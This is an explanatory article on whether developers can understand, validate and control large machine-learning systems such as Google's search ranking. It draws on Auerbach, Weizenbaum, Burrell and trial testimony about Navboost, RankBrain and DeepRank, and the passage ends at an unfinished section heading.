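# Are search rankings and other large machine-learning systems too complex for their own developers to understand or validate?

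## What exactly is claimed, and where does the claim come from?

Search engines, social media feeds, spam filters and fraud detectors sort far more items than people could ever look at. A search engine decides which of billions of web pages to put first, and a mail service decides which messages go to the junk folder. Engineers design these programs, but much of what the programs do depends on the pages and messages that come in, on what users click, and often on numbers calculated from past examples rather than chosen by an engineer. Engineers, legal scholars and journalists have therefore argued for years about how far the people who build such a system understand it, and whether they can check that it works. The dispute also matters to the law, because a regulator who asks a company to explain or correct a ranking needs somebody at the company who can.

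One influential version of the claim comes from a January 2015 review of *The Black Box Society*, law professor Frank Pasquale's book on hidden data collection and secret algorithms. The reviewer, David Auerbach, was a software engineer who had worked at Microsoft and Google and was then Slate's technology columnist. He called the book "an important read" but thought Pasquale had misjudged how much control the companies themselves have.

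MetaFilter's *The Code We Can't Control* (2015), a discussion thread about the review, reproduces its central passage. Auerbach had spent years inside Google, and because of that experience he attributes less intention to Google, Facebook and Apple than Pasquale does. He writes that computers that deal with real-life data "often fudge and even misinterpret", and that the reason for any particular decision matters less to the firm than whether the algorithm makes money overall. He also points to the scale of the task, asking "Who has the time to validate hundreds of millions of classifications?" He adds that the internal operations of these companies are confused as well as confusing.

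The passage is one insider's testimony, without a named system or an error rate. The remark about money also doesn't fit well with the rest, since a company that doesn't look into its program's reasons because doing so isn't profitable may still be able to find them. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil, recommending the review in mathbabe's *the black box society by frank pasquale* (2015), even concluded from it that engineers probably can fix the problems. A year later, Pasquale quoted the passage as an example of talk that helps companies deflect regulation.

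### Classifiers, signals and rankings

The "classifications" in Auerbach's question are the outputs of a classifier, a program that assigns each item to a category, such as spam or not spam. An essay in Eurozine on the history of black boxes describes a classifier small enough to follow in full. In 2008 the essayist wrote a Twitter bot that followed back everyone who followed it, except spammers. The code ran yes-or-no checks on each account, such as whether at least 18 of its latest 20 tweets contained links, whether none of those tweets was a reply, and whether its description used sales words such as "free" or "bargain". The bot added a point for each yes, subtracted one for each no, and treated any account with three or more points as a spammer.

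The answer to each question is a signal: a number that the program computes about an item and feeds into a score. In general form the score is

$$\text{score} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

where each $x$ is a signal and each $w$ is a weight, meaning how much that signal counts. In the Twitter bot every $x$ was +1 or −1, every weight was 1 and the threshold was 3, all because the essayist had said so.

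In machine learning, a procedure called training sets the weights instead of the developer. The developer collects accounts that people have already labelled as spam or genuine, and starts with arbitrary weights. Training compares the program's classifications with the labels and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. The result is a learned model whose weights nobody chose, although a person chose its general form and its data. Modern models have vastly more weights and combine them in more complicated ways than a single sum.

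The simple sum can still illustrate an example from Auerbach's review. An engineer asked why a program classified Person X as a potential terrorist, he wrote, may answer that X used the word "sarin" in an email, or that all the signals together tilted X into the terrorist bucket, "but no one signal was decisive". He thought machine learning was making the second kind of answer more common. Suppose ten signals each add 0.3 to X's score and the threshold is 2.5. The total is 3.0, so the program flags X. Without any one of the signals, the total would still be 2.7, which is enough to flag X, so no single signal decided the result, even though anyone can do the arithmetic.

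Readers on MetaFilter disagreed about whether this is a defect. One pointed out that a fair-minded person also weighs everything together, and that a janitor who searches for how to kill rats before the President's visit should not end up on a list because of three keywords. Others replied that learned weights can carry over the prejudice in the training data and make it hard to find. Both seem right, since spreading a decision over many signals can produce better verdicts but makes the bad ones harder to trace.

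A ranking system has a harder job than a classifier, because it decides which items a user sees and in what order. When someone searches for "how to descale a kettle", the search engine gathers pages that might match, computes signals for each (such as whether the words appear in the title or how many other sites link to the page), combines the signals into a score and sorts the pages by it. Engineers hand-craft some signals, meaning they choose or fit the formula and can adjust it directly. Others come from learned models. The ideal order of ten pages about kettles is harder to agree on than what counts as spam, because it depends on who is asking and on what other pages exist.

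Validation means gathering evidence that the outputs are good enough for a stated purpose. For a spam filter, the developer keeps some labelled messages out of training, runs the filter on them, and counts how much spam gets through and how much genuine mail goes to junk. Losing a job offer to the junk folder is worse than seeing an advertisement, so a single accuracy figure does not show whether the filter is good enough. For rankings, companies pay human raters to judge results under written guidelines, or run live experiments in which different users get different versions. None of these methods checks every item, which Auerbach's question seems to require.

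### What "understand" can mean

People who say that engineers do or do not understand a system often mean different things by "understand". Understanding the design means knowing what the system is for, what data it uses and how its parts fit together. Understanding the mechanism means knowing which internal steps turned a given input into a given output. Understanding the behaviour means knowing what outputs the system gives across the inputs it receives.

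People can know a system's design and measure its behaviour without understanding its mechanism. The Netflix Prize was a contest to predict how viewers would rate films, and Chris Volinsky, whose team won it, admitted in 2008 that his team's program had become a black box. When the Eurozine essayist later asked whether the quotation was fair, Volinsky confirmed it and said the final solution combined more than 800 models, with "no way to comprehend that fully". The team did not understand the mechanism, but it knew the design, having built it, and Netflix measured the behaviour by comparing predictions with ratings it had withheld from the contestants.

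The same essay gives the opposite case, a hypothetical chess program that contains no machine learning and simply holds a tree of every possible move. A beginner can read the rules behind every step, but the tree contains roughly $10^{120}$ different games, and nobody could survey what the program will do in all of them. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, made the general point in 1967 that programmers must be exact about spelling and punctuation for a program to run at all, but this exactness does not give them a precise idea of what the program will do.

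A story from the MetaFilter thread illustrates why it matters how a system works even when its behaviour looks fine, though it is an anonymous recollection and can serve only as an illustration. The commenter's group had trained a classifier to predict who was a credit risk, using a method that repeatedly picks the question that best separates good risks from bad. When an engineer looked inside, the first question was whether the person belonged to a social network aimed at a particular ethnic group. The group never told the client about the classifier. A test of overall accuracy would have missed the problem, but comparing results between ethnic groups might have caught it.

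### An older complaint

Auerbach tied the problem to machine learning, but computer scientists had been making similar complaints for more than half a century. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) already discussed programs that learn. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), described game-playing programs that assigned numerical weights to factors such as the value and mobility of the pieces, then searched the record of past games for the weights that corresponded best to winning. After 10 to 20 hours of this, a checkers program could beat its programmer. A learned spam filter works on the same principle. Wiener concluded that such techniques take away from the designer "an effective understanding of many of the stages" by which the machine reaches its conclusions. He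 did not think machines were incomprehensible in principle, but he feared that people would work out what a machine had done too late for it to matter.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied the complaint to ordinary hand-written software in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972). He argued that teams of programmers piece together the gigantic programs of government and the military over many years, and that most of those programmers have left by the time anyone uses the program, so no single person or small team understands its inner workings. As a result, decisions rest on criteria that nobody knows explicitly, and the system becomes immune to change because any substantial alteration is likely to break it. He contrasted these patchworks with Mathlab, a program for applied mathematics. A user who rejected one of Mathlab's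 results was, programming errors aside, disagreeing with a specific mathematical theory and could argue on that ground. The patchworks had no theory to dispute, and Weizenbaum wrote that responsibility had "altogether evaporated".

Weizenbaum cited target selection in Vietnam and Pentagon war games, but he did not report inspecting the programs. His prediction about immunity to change also fits modern feeds and search engines badly, since their owners change them all the time. His point about teams has held up better. Minsky had also noticed that once several programmers work on one program from separate terminals, it makes little sense to say that the computer only does what its programmer told it to do, because "there isn't any one programmer".

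By the 1980s the idea was familiar enough for a journalist to raise it in passing. Der Spiegel (1987) interviewed Weizenbaum together with Klaus Haefner, a German computer scientist who was far more hopeful about computers. The interviewer remarked that programmers often cannot check the complex operations of their own programs, so they treat them as black boxes and look only at what output an input produces. Haefner agreed, saying that people kept building systems too complicated to understand and that a computer that calculates unpredictably is dangerous.

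Weizenbaum's example that year was Globus, a simulation of the world economy with about ten thousand lines of code, which he doubted anyone could ever properly understand. Google's code runs to roughly two billion lines, according to Eurozine. Line counts are a crude measure, because even a single line can baffle a reader, but teams had clearly stopped understanding their systems as a whole long before learned models were common. Learned models add a further difficulty because even a small component can have inner workings that nobody wrote.

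### From programs to "meganets"

Auerbach returned to the subject in *Meganets* (2023) with a broader thesis. The book, as quoted by The Gospel Coalition, defines a meganet as a "persistent, evolving, and opaque data network" that controls how people see the world. A meganet consists of both the software and its users. According to the review in Law & Liberty, it has these traits whether the software runs on AI or on heuristics (rules of thumb). So the thesis no longer depends on machine learning, which the 2015 argument relied on heavily.

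Auerbach told The Listener that a meganet is never the same twice, because thousands of other users have reshaped it in the meantime. Search is one such feedback loop. Google ranks pages, site owners rewrite their pages to rank higher, and Google then has to rank pages that its earlier rankings helped to shape. *You think someone's in control of the internet*, Hachette Book Group's summary of Auerbach's book, concludes that Google can manage search but cannot control it.

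The summary's Facebook example is stronger than its Amazon one. After the 2016 US election, Facebook pushed shared news articles down its feed to calm things. Publishers such as BuzzFeed and Mashable lost much of their audience, while polarising posts spread in other ways. If that account is right, Facebook's engineers could change the ranking and still not get the result they wanted. In the Amazon example, sellers imitate even the company's own brands, which the summary treats as proof that Amazon is unable, rather than unwilling, to stop fakes. But the situation would look much the same from outside if Amazon had decided that policing fakes cost more than the fakes did.

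Auerbach also holds that people can tame meganets even if they cannot control them. By "control" he must then mean more than influence, presumably the ability to get the intended result and little else.

### Opaque to whom?

*How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), by the sociologist Jenna Burrell, is still a standard account of opacity, in which someone affected by or responsible for a system cannot tell how or why it produced an output. Burrell identified three sources of opacity. First, companies keep their code secret to protect it from competitors or from people who would game it. Second, most people cannot read code, so publishing it would alone do little to help them understand the system. Third, machine learning works by adjusting a great many numbers at once to fit data, which does not match the way people reason and look for meaning.

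Secrecy and technical illiteracy mainly affect outsiders. They don't explain why developers would fail to understand their own system, since an engineer with access to the code can read it. The mismatch affects developers too, as does the problem Weizenbaum described of large teams and departed colleagues. Arguments about "black boxes" often fail to separate these causes, and so treat the public's inability to see how Google's systems work as evidence that Google doesn't understand them either.

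### Five claims folded into one

Auerbach's passage, and the debate that grew out of it, contain at least five separate claims:

1. Engineers cannot explain single outputs.
2. Engineers cannot grasp the whole system.
3. Engineers cannot validate the system.
4. Engineers cannot control the system's effects.
5. Outside oversight is therefore futile.

Any one of these claims could be true while the rest are false. For example, Volinsky's team could not give a readable reason for any individual film prediction, but Netflix easily validated the predictions as a whole.

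Engineers can have good reason to trust a system they don't fully understand, as they do with aircraft. According to Eurozine, the electronics that carry a pilot's commands are too complex for anyone to understand completely in a reasonable time. Manufacturers therefore have separate teams write different software for the same safety-critical task, and test that the versions agree when given the same inputs. If one of three versions then disagrees, the other two override it.

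Developers can fully understand a system and still be unable to validate it. Suppose a music service's only rule is to play more of whatever genre the listener heard last. Anyone can understand the rule and explain each choice. But if the service plays a genre for long enough, some listeners will come to like it, and their tastes will no longer be an independent standard for checking the recommendations.

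Developers can lose control of a system even when they understand how it works. Blizzard created gold in its game Warcraft as a way of keeping score. Players began to buy it from one another with real money, and according to Hachette Book Group's summary, as many as 400,000 people ended up with jobs gathering it. The designers understood how the gold worked but had not foreseen what people would do with it.

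The claim that oversight is futile has the largest consequences, but Auerbach does not make it in his 2015 passage. He comes closer in *Meganets*, where he calls it a mistake to think that better regulation or break-ups would turn such companies into better citizens. Even if engineers could not explain, grasp, validate or control their systems, an outside body might still restrict what data goes in or where a company may use the results. Oversight can also fail for a system that its developers understand perfectly. If a company keeps a ten-line rule secret and no court or regulator can make it hand the rule over, outsiders may never learn what it is.

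## How does Google rank pages, and how much of it do its engineers understand?

Most of what outsiders know about how Google's ranking system works comes from a lawsuit the US government filed in 2020, accusing Google of illegally maintaining a monopoly in search. Pandu Nayak, the vice-president who led the ranking team, testified for Google at the trial on 18 October 2023. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24 (Morning Session)* (2023) records his stage-by-stage explanation of the system to the judge.

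### From trillions of pages to ten

When someone searches for "how to descale a kettle", Google has already done much of the work. The web has trillions of pages, many of them spam, and Google keeps an index of the hundreds of billions that it hopes are useful. Like the index at the back of a book, it has a list of the pages on which each word occurs. Google takes the lists for the words in the query and keeps the pages that appear on all of them. A query can match millions of pages, too many to examine in a fraction of a second, so Google sorts the lists in advance to put the pages likely to be good first, and stops retrieving at tens of thousands.

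A round of scoring that takes little computation then cuts the tens of thousands of pages to several hundred, and a more careful round puts those in order. Deep-learning models, which are learned and have many layers of calculation, can adjust the scores at this point. Under cross-examination that afternoon, Nayak said that RankBrain, the oldest of these models, scores only the top 20 or 30 pages because running it on hundreds would take too much computation (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial*, 2023). The system sorts the final scores and shows about ten links.

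The stages make some failures easier to trace. If a good page about kettles doesn't show up, an engineer can check whether the index contains it, whether retrieval selected it, and what scores it got afterwards. A later stage can seldom restore a page that an earlier one dropped.

### Clicks, words and trust

Navboost is probably the easiest signal to understand, because it is essentially a table of past clicks. For each query made in the last 13 months, it counts the clicks on each result, separately for different places and for phones and desktop computers. If most people who searched for kettle advice clicked on the same page, Navboost raises that page's score for later searches, but it cannot raise the score of a page that nobody has clicked on.

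An internal newsletter from 2014, which a government lawyer read out to Nayak, gives an example of Navboost going wrong. On phones, the most-clicked result for "Norton Pub" was a page about a pub in Rochester, New York, which was useless to people who wanted a Norton pub somewhere else. Google's analysts could see what had happened because Navboost's table holds only counts of clicks, and dividing the counts by location is an obvious remedy. Google can also test Navboost as a whole. In 2017 it cut the table from 18 months of clicks to 13 and found no meaningful change in the quality of results.

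Hyung-Jin Kim, a Google engineer who spent many years developing Navboost, described the other main signals in a February 2025 interview. The interview notes became a trial exhibit, the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025). Topicality measures how relevant a page is to the query. It combines at least the links that point to the page, the words on the page, and how long earlier visitors stayed before returning to the search results. Page quality measures how trustworthy a page is, and it stays mostly the same from one query to the next. PageRank, the link-based measure Google started with, is now one input to page quality. Most of the quality signal comes from the page itself, according to a later court ruling reported by Search Engine Roundtable (2025).

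Kim started the page quality team about 17 years before the interview, when content farms were paying students 50 cents an article to write thousands of them on every topic. Click data alone would not have solved that problem. Nayak testified that small improvements in page quality tend to make click figures slightly worse, because people like clickbait and miss it when it's removed.

Even a signal with a simple formula can depend on data that no engineer wrote. In an internal talk (Google, 2023), a speaker said that a great many ranking systems use logs of what people searched for and clicked on. The engineers know exactly how one such system, Navboost, counts clicks, but they can't know what click data it will contain next month.

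### The change in 2015

During Nayak's first decade at Google, from 2004 to 2014, the search team used little machine learning. He called this a "deeply philosophical position". The engineers wrote ranking functions by hand so that when something went wrong, as it reliably did, they could find which part of the system had caused it. They let a computer fit some of the numbers in their formulas but kept the formulas understandable.

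Until Google introduced RankBrain in 2015, its search engineers deliberately avoided the kind of model that worried Auerbach. He published his remarks about uncontrollable algorithms in January of that year, so what he had seen of search ranking as an employee came from before the change. His experience may have come from other parts of the company, but it is weak evidence about ranking.

RankBrain is a neural network, a learned model built from many simple connected units. It scores how relevant a page is to a query by turning words into long lists of numbers, called embeddings, with similar lists for words with similar meanings. If it has learned that a page suits "descale a kettle", it will probably give the page a good score for "remove limescale from a kettle" too, even if nobody has typed that before. Google's Gary Illyes gave the example "can i beat Mario Bros without using a walkthrough"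 in Search Engine Land's *#SMX Advanced keynote* (2016). The meaning of that query depends on "without", a small word that a search engine might drop.

RankBrain ignores word order, so it treats "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" as the same. DeepRank, a later model, takes word order into account. Google built it on BERT, a language model its researchers published in 2018. Nayak gave the example of the query "can you get medicine for someone pharmacy". Before DeepRank, Google's top result was about filling prescriptions in general. Afterwards, it was a page about whether a friend or relative may collect a patient's prescription. Nayak said RankBrain had brought the biggest improvement of any single launch he could remember, and DeepRank the biggest since.

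RankEmbed works mainly at the retrieval stage. It gives every query and every page its own list of numbers, $q$ and $d$, and measures how well they match by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results:

$$q \cdot d = q_1d_1 + q_2d_2 + \dots + q_nd_n$$

Google adds the pages with the highest values to those it found through the word lists, so it can include pages that don't contain the words of the query. In court, Nayak said RankEmbed was especially helpful for rare queries, but in a January 2025 interview he said it could perform poorly on them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025). Both statements can be true, because a model that would rank pages badly on its own can still be useful for suggesting a few extra pages if other signals push its worst suggestions down.

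### Tracing a single result

In the January interview, Nayak typed "james allan umass" into Google and opened an internal debugging window. The window showed how the system had expanded the query, for instance by treating "umass" as the University of Massachusetts and allowing for the spelling "Allen". A table listed the total score of each of the ten links and its score on every top-level signal. Nayak could also pick two links and see where their scores differed.

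This works because of the way Google puts the signals together. A top-level signal, such as page quality, is a weighted sum of the logarithms of more basic "raw" signals:

$$S = a_1\log x_1 + a_2\log x_2 + \dots + a_n\log x_n$$

If $x_1$ doubles, $S$ rises by $a_1\log 2$, whatever the values of the other signals. An engineer can therefore calculate how much each raw signal contributed to a page's score, and predict the effect of changing one without considering the rest. Google also designs its signals to be monotonic, meaning a higher value always pushes a page in the same direction.

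Here is an invented comparison of two pages about kettles, assuming that the total is a plain sum:

| Signal | Page A | Page B |
|---|---|---|
| Topicality | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Clicks | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Page quality | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| DeepRank | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Total | 4.3 | 4.6 |

Page B scores 0.3 higher than page A overall. The first three signals together put page A ahead by 0.5, but DeepRank puts page B ahead by 0.8. The engineer can therefore explain that page B ranks first because of DeepRank. The engineer can also look up why page A scored better for clicks in a table of counts, but there is nothing comparable to look up for why DeepRank scored page B higher.

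### A curve that an engineer can move

Kim said that almost every signal other than RankBrain and DeepRank is hand-crafted, like the click table. He said Google prefers hand-crafted signals because engineers know what to fix when something breaks.

Hand-crafting usually means choosing a curve. An engineer looks at the data for a signal, takes a function such as a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1) and works out where the threshold should be. A made-up signal shows how this works. Let $x$ be the number of other websites that link to a page, and let the score be

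$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.5(x-m)}}$$

The midpoint $m$ is the number of links at which a page scores 0.5. The 0.5 in the formula controls how steep the curve is. With $m = 10$, a page with 14 links scores 0.88. If spammers learn to get 14 links easily, the engineer can raise $m$ to 14, which lowers that page's score to 0.50.

The engineer can also work out in advance what this does to every other page:

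| Links to the page | Score with $m = 10$ | Score with $m = 14$ |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 12 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 14 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Pages with about 12 links lose the most, and well-linked pages lose almost nothing. No page overtakes another on this signal, because the curve still rises throughout. The engineer may have chosen a bad midpoint, which will hurt honest sites with 12 links, but the mistake is easy to find and changing one number reverses it.

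A trained network has no $m$. It may well have learned that pages with few links are less reliable, but the effect of links would be spread over many weights that also affect how it handles other pages and queries. An engineer who changed one of those weights could not easily tell what else would change. The usual options are to retrain the network on different data, or to leave it alone and give its output less influence on the total. The second option is quick, but it reduces the effect of the network's good outputs along with the bad ones.

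"Hand-crafted" is a slightly misleading word, though. Kim said that an engineer picks the midpoint by eye only in the extreme case. For most signals Google runs a regression, a statistical procedure that finds the numbers that best fit data such as clicks and human ratings. An internal presentation quoted in Search Engine Land's *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google's Pandu Nayak* describes a million human ratings as more than enough to tune the curves, using a tool called RankLab and human judgement. So a computer calculates many of these numbers too. The curves are understandable because each has only a few numbers, and every number has a meaning. Google's October 2017 slides, *Lessons from the Deep*, place the company's methods on a spectrum from counting and rules of thumb through simple machine learning to deep learning, which seems a better description than two separate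 categories.

Nayak's interview includes a case where engineers used this kind of understanding. An early signal compared how often Google showed a link with how often people clicked on it. People tend to click on whatever comes first, so for a query such as "currency conversion" the first link would look better than the second even if it wasn't, and the signal would have kept it there. After engineers noticed this, one of them modified the signal to account for a link's position. In another case, news reports revealed that Google's top result for "did the Holocaust occur" came from a Holocaust denier, and Google changed its ranking to put reliable results first. In both cases, somebody first had to notice that the results were bad. Engineers who know how a signal works can repair it more easily, but that knowledge doesn't let them predict which queries will go wrong.

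### Google and Bing

Kim said that Microsoft, by contrast with Google, builds very complex systems that use machine learning to optimise functions. He said this makes it hard to know where to fix a problem, and that deep learning has made this worse. He called Google's approach a big advantage over Bing, Microsoft's search engine.

It's hard to give this much weight, because it is an engineer's description of a competitor's private code. Nayak was more careful under oath. He had never worked at Microsoft and could only have guessed at how its system worked. When a government lawyer asked whether Microsoft had used more machine learning than Google in 2014 and 2015, Nayak replied that "we had heard" Microsoft used a lot. He said he had not heard that Microsoft was still using more than Google between 2015 and 2017.

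Even if Kim is right about Microsoft's methods, they may not explain why Google does better. Nayak told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that Google had led Bing by three or four points on Google's main quality measure, where removing all of Wikipedia would lower Google's score by about half a point. But he also said Google's index contained most of the pages that Bing returned, while Bing's index was missing a meaningful share of the pages that Google returned. Bing couldn't show pages it didn't have, however easy its ranking was to debug. The comparison does at least show that engineers regard understandability as a trade-off, and they can have more of it if they are willing to use simpler models.

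### Who was on the call

Kim gave his interview to people preparing Google's legal defence. An in-house Google lawyer was on the call with two lawyers from Williams & Connolly, the firm that represented Google at the trial. Several people from the consulting firm Cornerstone were also on the call, as was James Allan, a computer science professor acting as an expert witness. The judge had already found against Google and was about to consider remedies, which might include making it share data with competitors.

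This gave Google a reason to stress how much human skill had gone into the signals, and the argument that rivals could easily copy them from Google's data appears several times in the notes. According to the marketing agency Momentic, the court later refused to make Google hand over its ranking signals because they were largely "a product of engineering and innovation". Kim had also given much of his career to the systems he was describing, and few people in that position would call their own work incomprehensible.

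The notes are also a summary, and are imprecise in places. They describe RankBrain as based on a large language model, which doesn't match the 2015 network that Nayak described in court. They omit RankEmbed from the list of exceptions, although Nayak named it as one of Google's three main deep-learning models for ranking.

On the other hand, the notes appear among the government's exhibits in the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. Google LLC [2020]* (2025), and Google did not publish them to make a point. Other evidence also supports the main claim. Nayak had said much the same under oath 16 months earlier, and the internal presentation about RankLab mentions tuning curves. Kim is probably right that Google's engineers designed most of the signals and can adjust them.

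But he was counting signals, and their number doesn't show how much each one affects the ranking. The count is also unclear. Nayak spoke of "several hundred" signals in his testimony and of more than 100 raw signals in his interview. Google once put the figure at more than 200, and an employee explained that many of those had over 50 variations. More importantly, one learned signal can matter more than dozens of hand-crafted ones. Google relies mostly on hand-crafted signals to narrow tens of thousands of pages to a few hundred, but users never see that step. RankBrain acts on the top 20 or 30, where a small change in score decides which page comes first and which falls off the first screen. Even if nearly all of the signals are hand-crafted, learned models could therefore determine much of the order that users see.

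### "Not as much what it's doing"

Google's engineers have been fairly open about the limits of their understanding. In March 2016, the moderator of a session at SMX West, a conference for search marketers, asked Paul Haahr, a senior ranking engineer, how RankBrain fitted in. Bruce Clay's *How Google Works* (2016), a set of notes taken during the session, records his answer as "We understand how it works but not as much what it's doing." *Q&A with Paul Haahr, Ranking Engineer at Google, SMX West 2016* (Collins, 2016) paraphrases him as saying that even understanding how it works had taken much effort.

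The remark became better known in a stronger form. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Paul Haahr* (2016) reported it under a headline saying that Google didn't fully understand RankBrain, although the article mentions that Haahr was partly joking. His own words fit the distinction between design and mechanism quite well. He knew what kind of network RankBrain was, what went into it and where it acted in the pipeline, but not how the trained network turned its inputs into a particular score. A half-joke about a system that was about a year old is thin evidence by itself, but Haahr returned to the subject. In November 2017 he recommended a newspaper article about AI systems that cannot explain themselves and wrote that these issues "are coming up at work every day", as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Engineer Cites Complexities Around AI Algorithms Explaining Themselves* (2017).

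Nayak testified similarly about DeepRank. When the government's lawyer asked whether it had learned about the world as well as language, Nayak was confident that it had learned something about both, but said he would be "hard-pressed to give you a crisp statement" of what. An internal newsletter that the lawyer read aloud describes DeepRank as a model that "seems to" have the capacity to learn common sense, but not nearly enough to learn everything about what users prefer. Google's engineers had built DeepRank and chosen its training data, but they were still inferring what it had learned from its behavior.

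This gap is real, but smaller than Auerbach's phrase about code "we can't control" suggests. Nayak could say what DeepRank was for and which data Google had trained it on, and point to queries it had improved, but he could not turn what it had learned into rules that people could check one by one.

### Keeping the models in their place

Earlier in Nayak's testimony, before the questions about DeepRank, the judge had asked how these models work together when someone searches. Nayak answered that Google wants to use deep-learning systems because they are powerful, but that they are much harder to understand. So Google keeps a ranking system that its engineers understand and feeds the models' outputs into it as additional signals, which leaves it with what he called "a modicum of control".

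In the invented comparison above, DeepRank's 1.2 is one row in a table and doesn't decide the ranking alone. Google can cap that number or balance it against page quality. If DeepRank started scoring some kind of bad page too highly, the engineers could limit the damage before they understood the cause.

Google seems to have followed this policy before the lawsuit gave it a reason to publicize it. A 2019 presentation states that the company is not turning ranking over entirely to deep learning, and gives the reason as "Still a black box, various protections to limit model." Nayak agreed when he saw the slide in court. He thought letting deep learning run all of ranking would be risky for Google or anyone else, because the result would be very hard to control.

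Besides the wish for control, parts of ranking stayed hand-crafted partly because the alternatives were too slow or too small. According to the same presentation, deep learning didn't scale as well as traditional data mining. In an email quoted by Search Engine Land, Google engineer Eric Lehman argued that search relevance might not "fall quickly to deep ML", because Google relied on memorisation systems much larger than any machine-learning model of the time. The article suggests that these may be deep-learning systems under another name, but Nayak's testimony makes clear that Navboost is one of the memorisation systems. As models become cheaper to run and more capable, these limits matter less, leaving control as the remaining reason to keep parts of ranking hand-crafted.

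### Taking DeepRank apart

Google has also tried to make the learned models easier to understand. Nayak said in his interview that Google had found it could decompose DeepRank's output into signals that resembled the traditional ones. Kim mentioned eDeepRank, a system with the same purpose, but didn't know much about its details. Kim's limited knowledge is unsurprising, since hundreds of people have worked on web ranking over 20 years, according to Google's *Ranking for Research*.

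In the invented comparison, DeepRank gave page B a score of 1.2. A decomposed version might split this into 0.7 for how well the page matches the topic and 0.5 for how trustworthy it seems. The engineer could compare these with the traditional topicality and quality scores for the same page. If the model's trustworthiness score were far higher than the traditional quality score, the engineer would know which part of the model to suspect and could reduce that part's contribution without changing the rest.

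This would be considerably more informative than a single number, but the engineer would still know only that DeepRank rated page B highly for trustworthiness, not what on the page led to that rating. The parts might also be mislabeled. A component that usually rises and falls with page quality may be tracking something else, such as a formal writing style, and the error would be visible only on pages where style and quality diverge. Neither interview explains how Google does the decomposition or how much of DeepRank's output the familiar parts account for. Nayak did say that combining the traditional signals with the predicted ones gave better results. This is a good reason for Google to use the method, but better rankings don't show that the explanation accurately describes what happens inside the model.

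### When language models write the answer

When Kim described Search, Google was planning to rebuild it. Three weeks earlier, Nayak had told Google's lawyers that the company was rethinking its search system from the ground up, with a more prominent role for large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and can write language as well as interpret it. The plans covered retrieval, ranking and the display of results, and one remaining constraint was how long such models take to run.

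Google had already been using them indirectly. MUM, a language model from 2021 with about a thousand times as many internal numbers as BERT, was too slow to run on every search, so engineers used it to train smaller models that could. By Nayak's count, MUM contributed to about 90 launches in a year. One of these improved the box of helpline numbers that Google shows to people who seem to be suicidal. A classifier has to distinguish their queries from ones like "Suicide Girls", which Nayak said was the name of a band. The version based on MUM doubled the coverage in seven languages. Kim mentioned the same box as an example of painstaking manual work on curves and thresholds. Both descriptions can be right, because a learned model can produce a score while an engineer sets by hand the threshold it must cross for the box to appear. Engineers can adjust a signal of this kind even though nobody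 can fully explain how the model produces it.

Learned models play an even larger part when a language model writes the answer. The model in Google's Gemini app can base its answers on web pages, which it gets from a service called FastSearch. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), its September ruling on remedies, describes FastSearch as a technology that "rapidly generates limited organic search results" and "is derived primarily from the RankEmbed model", as quoted in Search Engine Journal. So a learned model, which Kim's list of exceptions left out, mainly determines which pages Gemini gets. A search marketer quoted in the same article guesses that FastSearch skips many of the spam and quality signals.

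Kim's description probably held for ordinary links in February 2025. Even then, it did not hold for FastSearch, and it does not cover the next step, in which a language model turns the pages into a few paragraphs. Nayak's debugging window can show why one link ranked above another, but ranking scores do not show why the model wrote a particular sentence or ignored a page it had received. Neither engineer's account covers 2026, and Search Engine Roundtable warned even in 2025 that the court documents might not describe Search as it worked at the time. If Google has carried out the plans Nayak described, the hand-crafted share of ranking has since shrunk, though Google could have kept nearly all of its old signals and given them less weight.

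## Why can a trained model's reasons not simply be read from its code?

If a program flags Auerbach's Person X because of the word "sarin", X can dispute that reason, perhaps by explaining that the email was about a chemistry lesson. It is less clear what X could do when the reason is a sum of signals and no single signal is decisive.

Suppose that a program flags anyone who scores at least 1.5, and that five signals each add 0.4 to X's score, for a total of 2.0. If any one signal were removed, X would score 1.6 and the program would still flag X. If any two were removed, X would score 1.2 and the program would not flag X. Removing any of the ten possible pairs has the same effect, so no one signal can be singled out as the reason for the decision, even in a complete account of it.

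Better tools would not help here, because there is no further fact for them to uncover. The engineer can only pick the most useful of the ten answers, such as the pair of signals that X could most easily change. The same limit applies to a hand-written program that adds up points, so it does not come from machine learning. Trained models also have other difficulties, some of which research can reduce.

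### What the code contains

The code that runs a neural network mostly repeats a few operations, such as multiplying lists of numbers and adding up the results. It can be nearly the same for a model that filters spam and a model that ranks pages. The models differ in their weights, the numbers set by training, which are stored in a separate file. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the insides of neural networks, says that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." An engineer who reads the code therefore learns about the model's design but very little about how it arrives at its outputs.

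Reading the weights helps more, at least when the model is simple. Jenna Burrell, who distinguished this kind of opacity from secrecy and technical illiteracy, examined a small spam filter in her 2016 article. The filter recorded which words from a fixed list an email contained, but not their order, and training gave each word a weight. Anyone can sort the words by weight, and ordinary words like "our", "click" and "guarantee" were near the top.

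A person spots a Nigerian advance-fee scam by recognising the story of a stranger who has a fortune and needs help moving it. The spam filter doesn't represent that story and only adds up small weights for common words. Its developer can therefore explain a score exactly, but the explanation won't resemble the reason a person would give for calling the message spam.

Burrell's filter was also unusually easy to inspect, because each word had its own weight. The MetaFilter commenter whose group found a question about an ethnic social network at the root of its credit classifier said that many other methods would have hidden the problem. Some of them define a credit risk as a person whose data falls on one side of a boundary in a space with infinitely many dimensions, so a developer cannot sort the dimensions and look at the top ones.

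### Fifty million pairs

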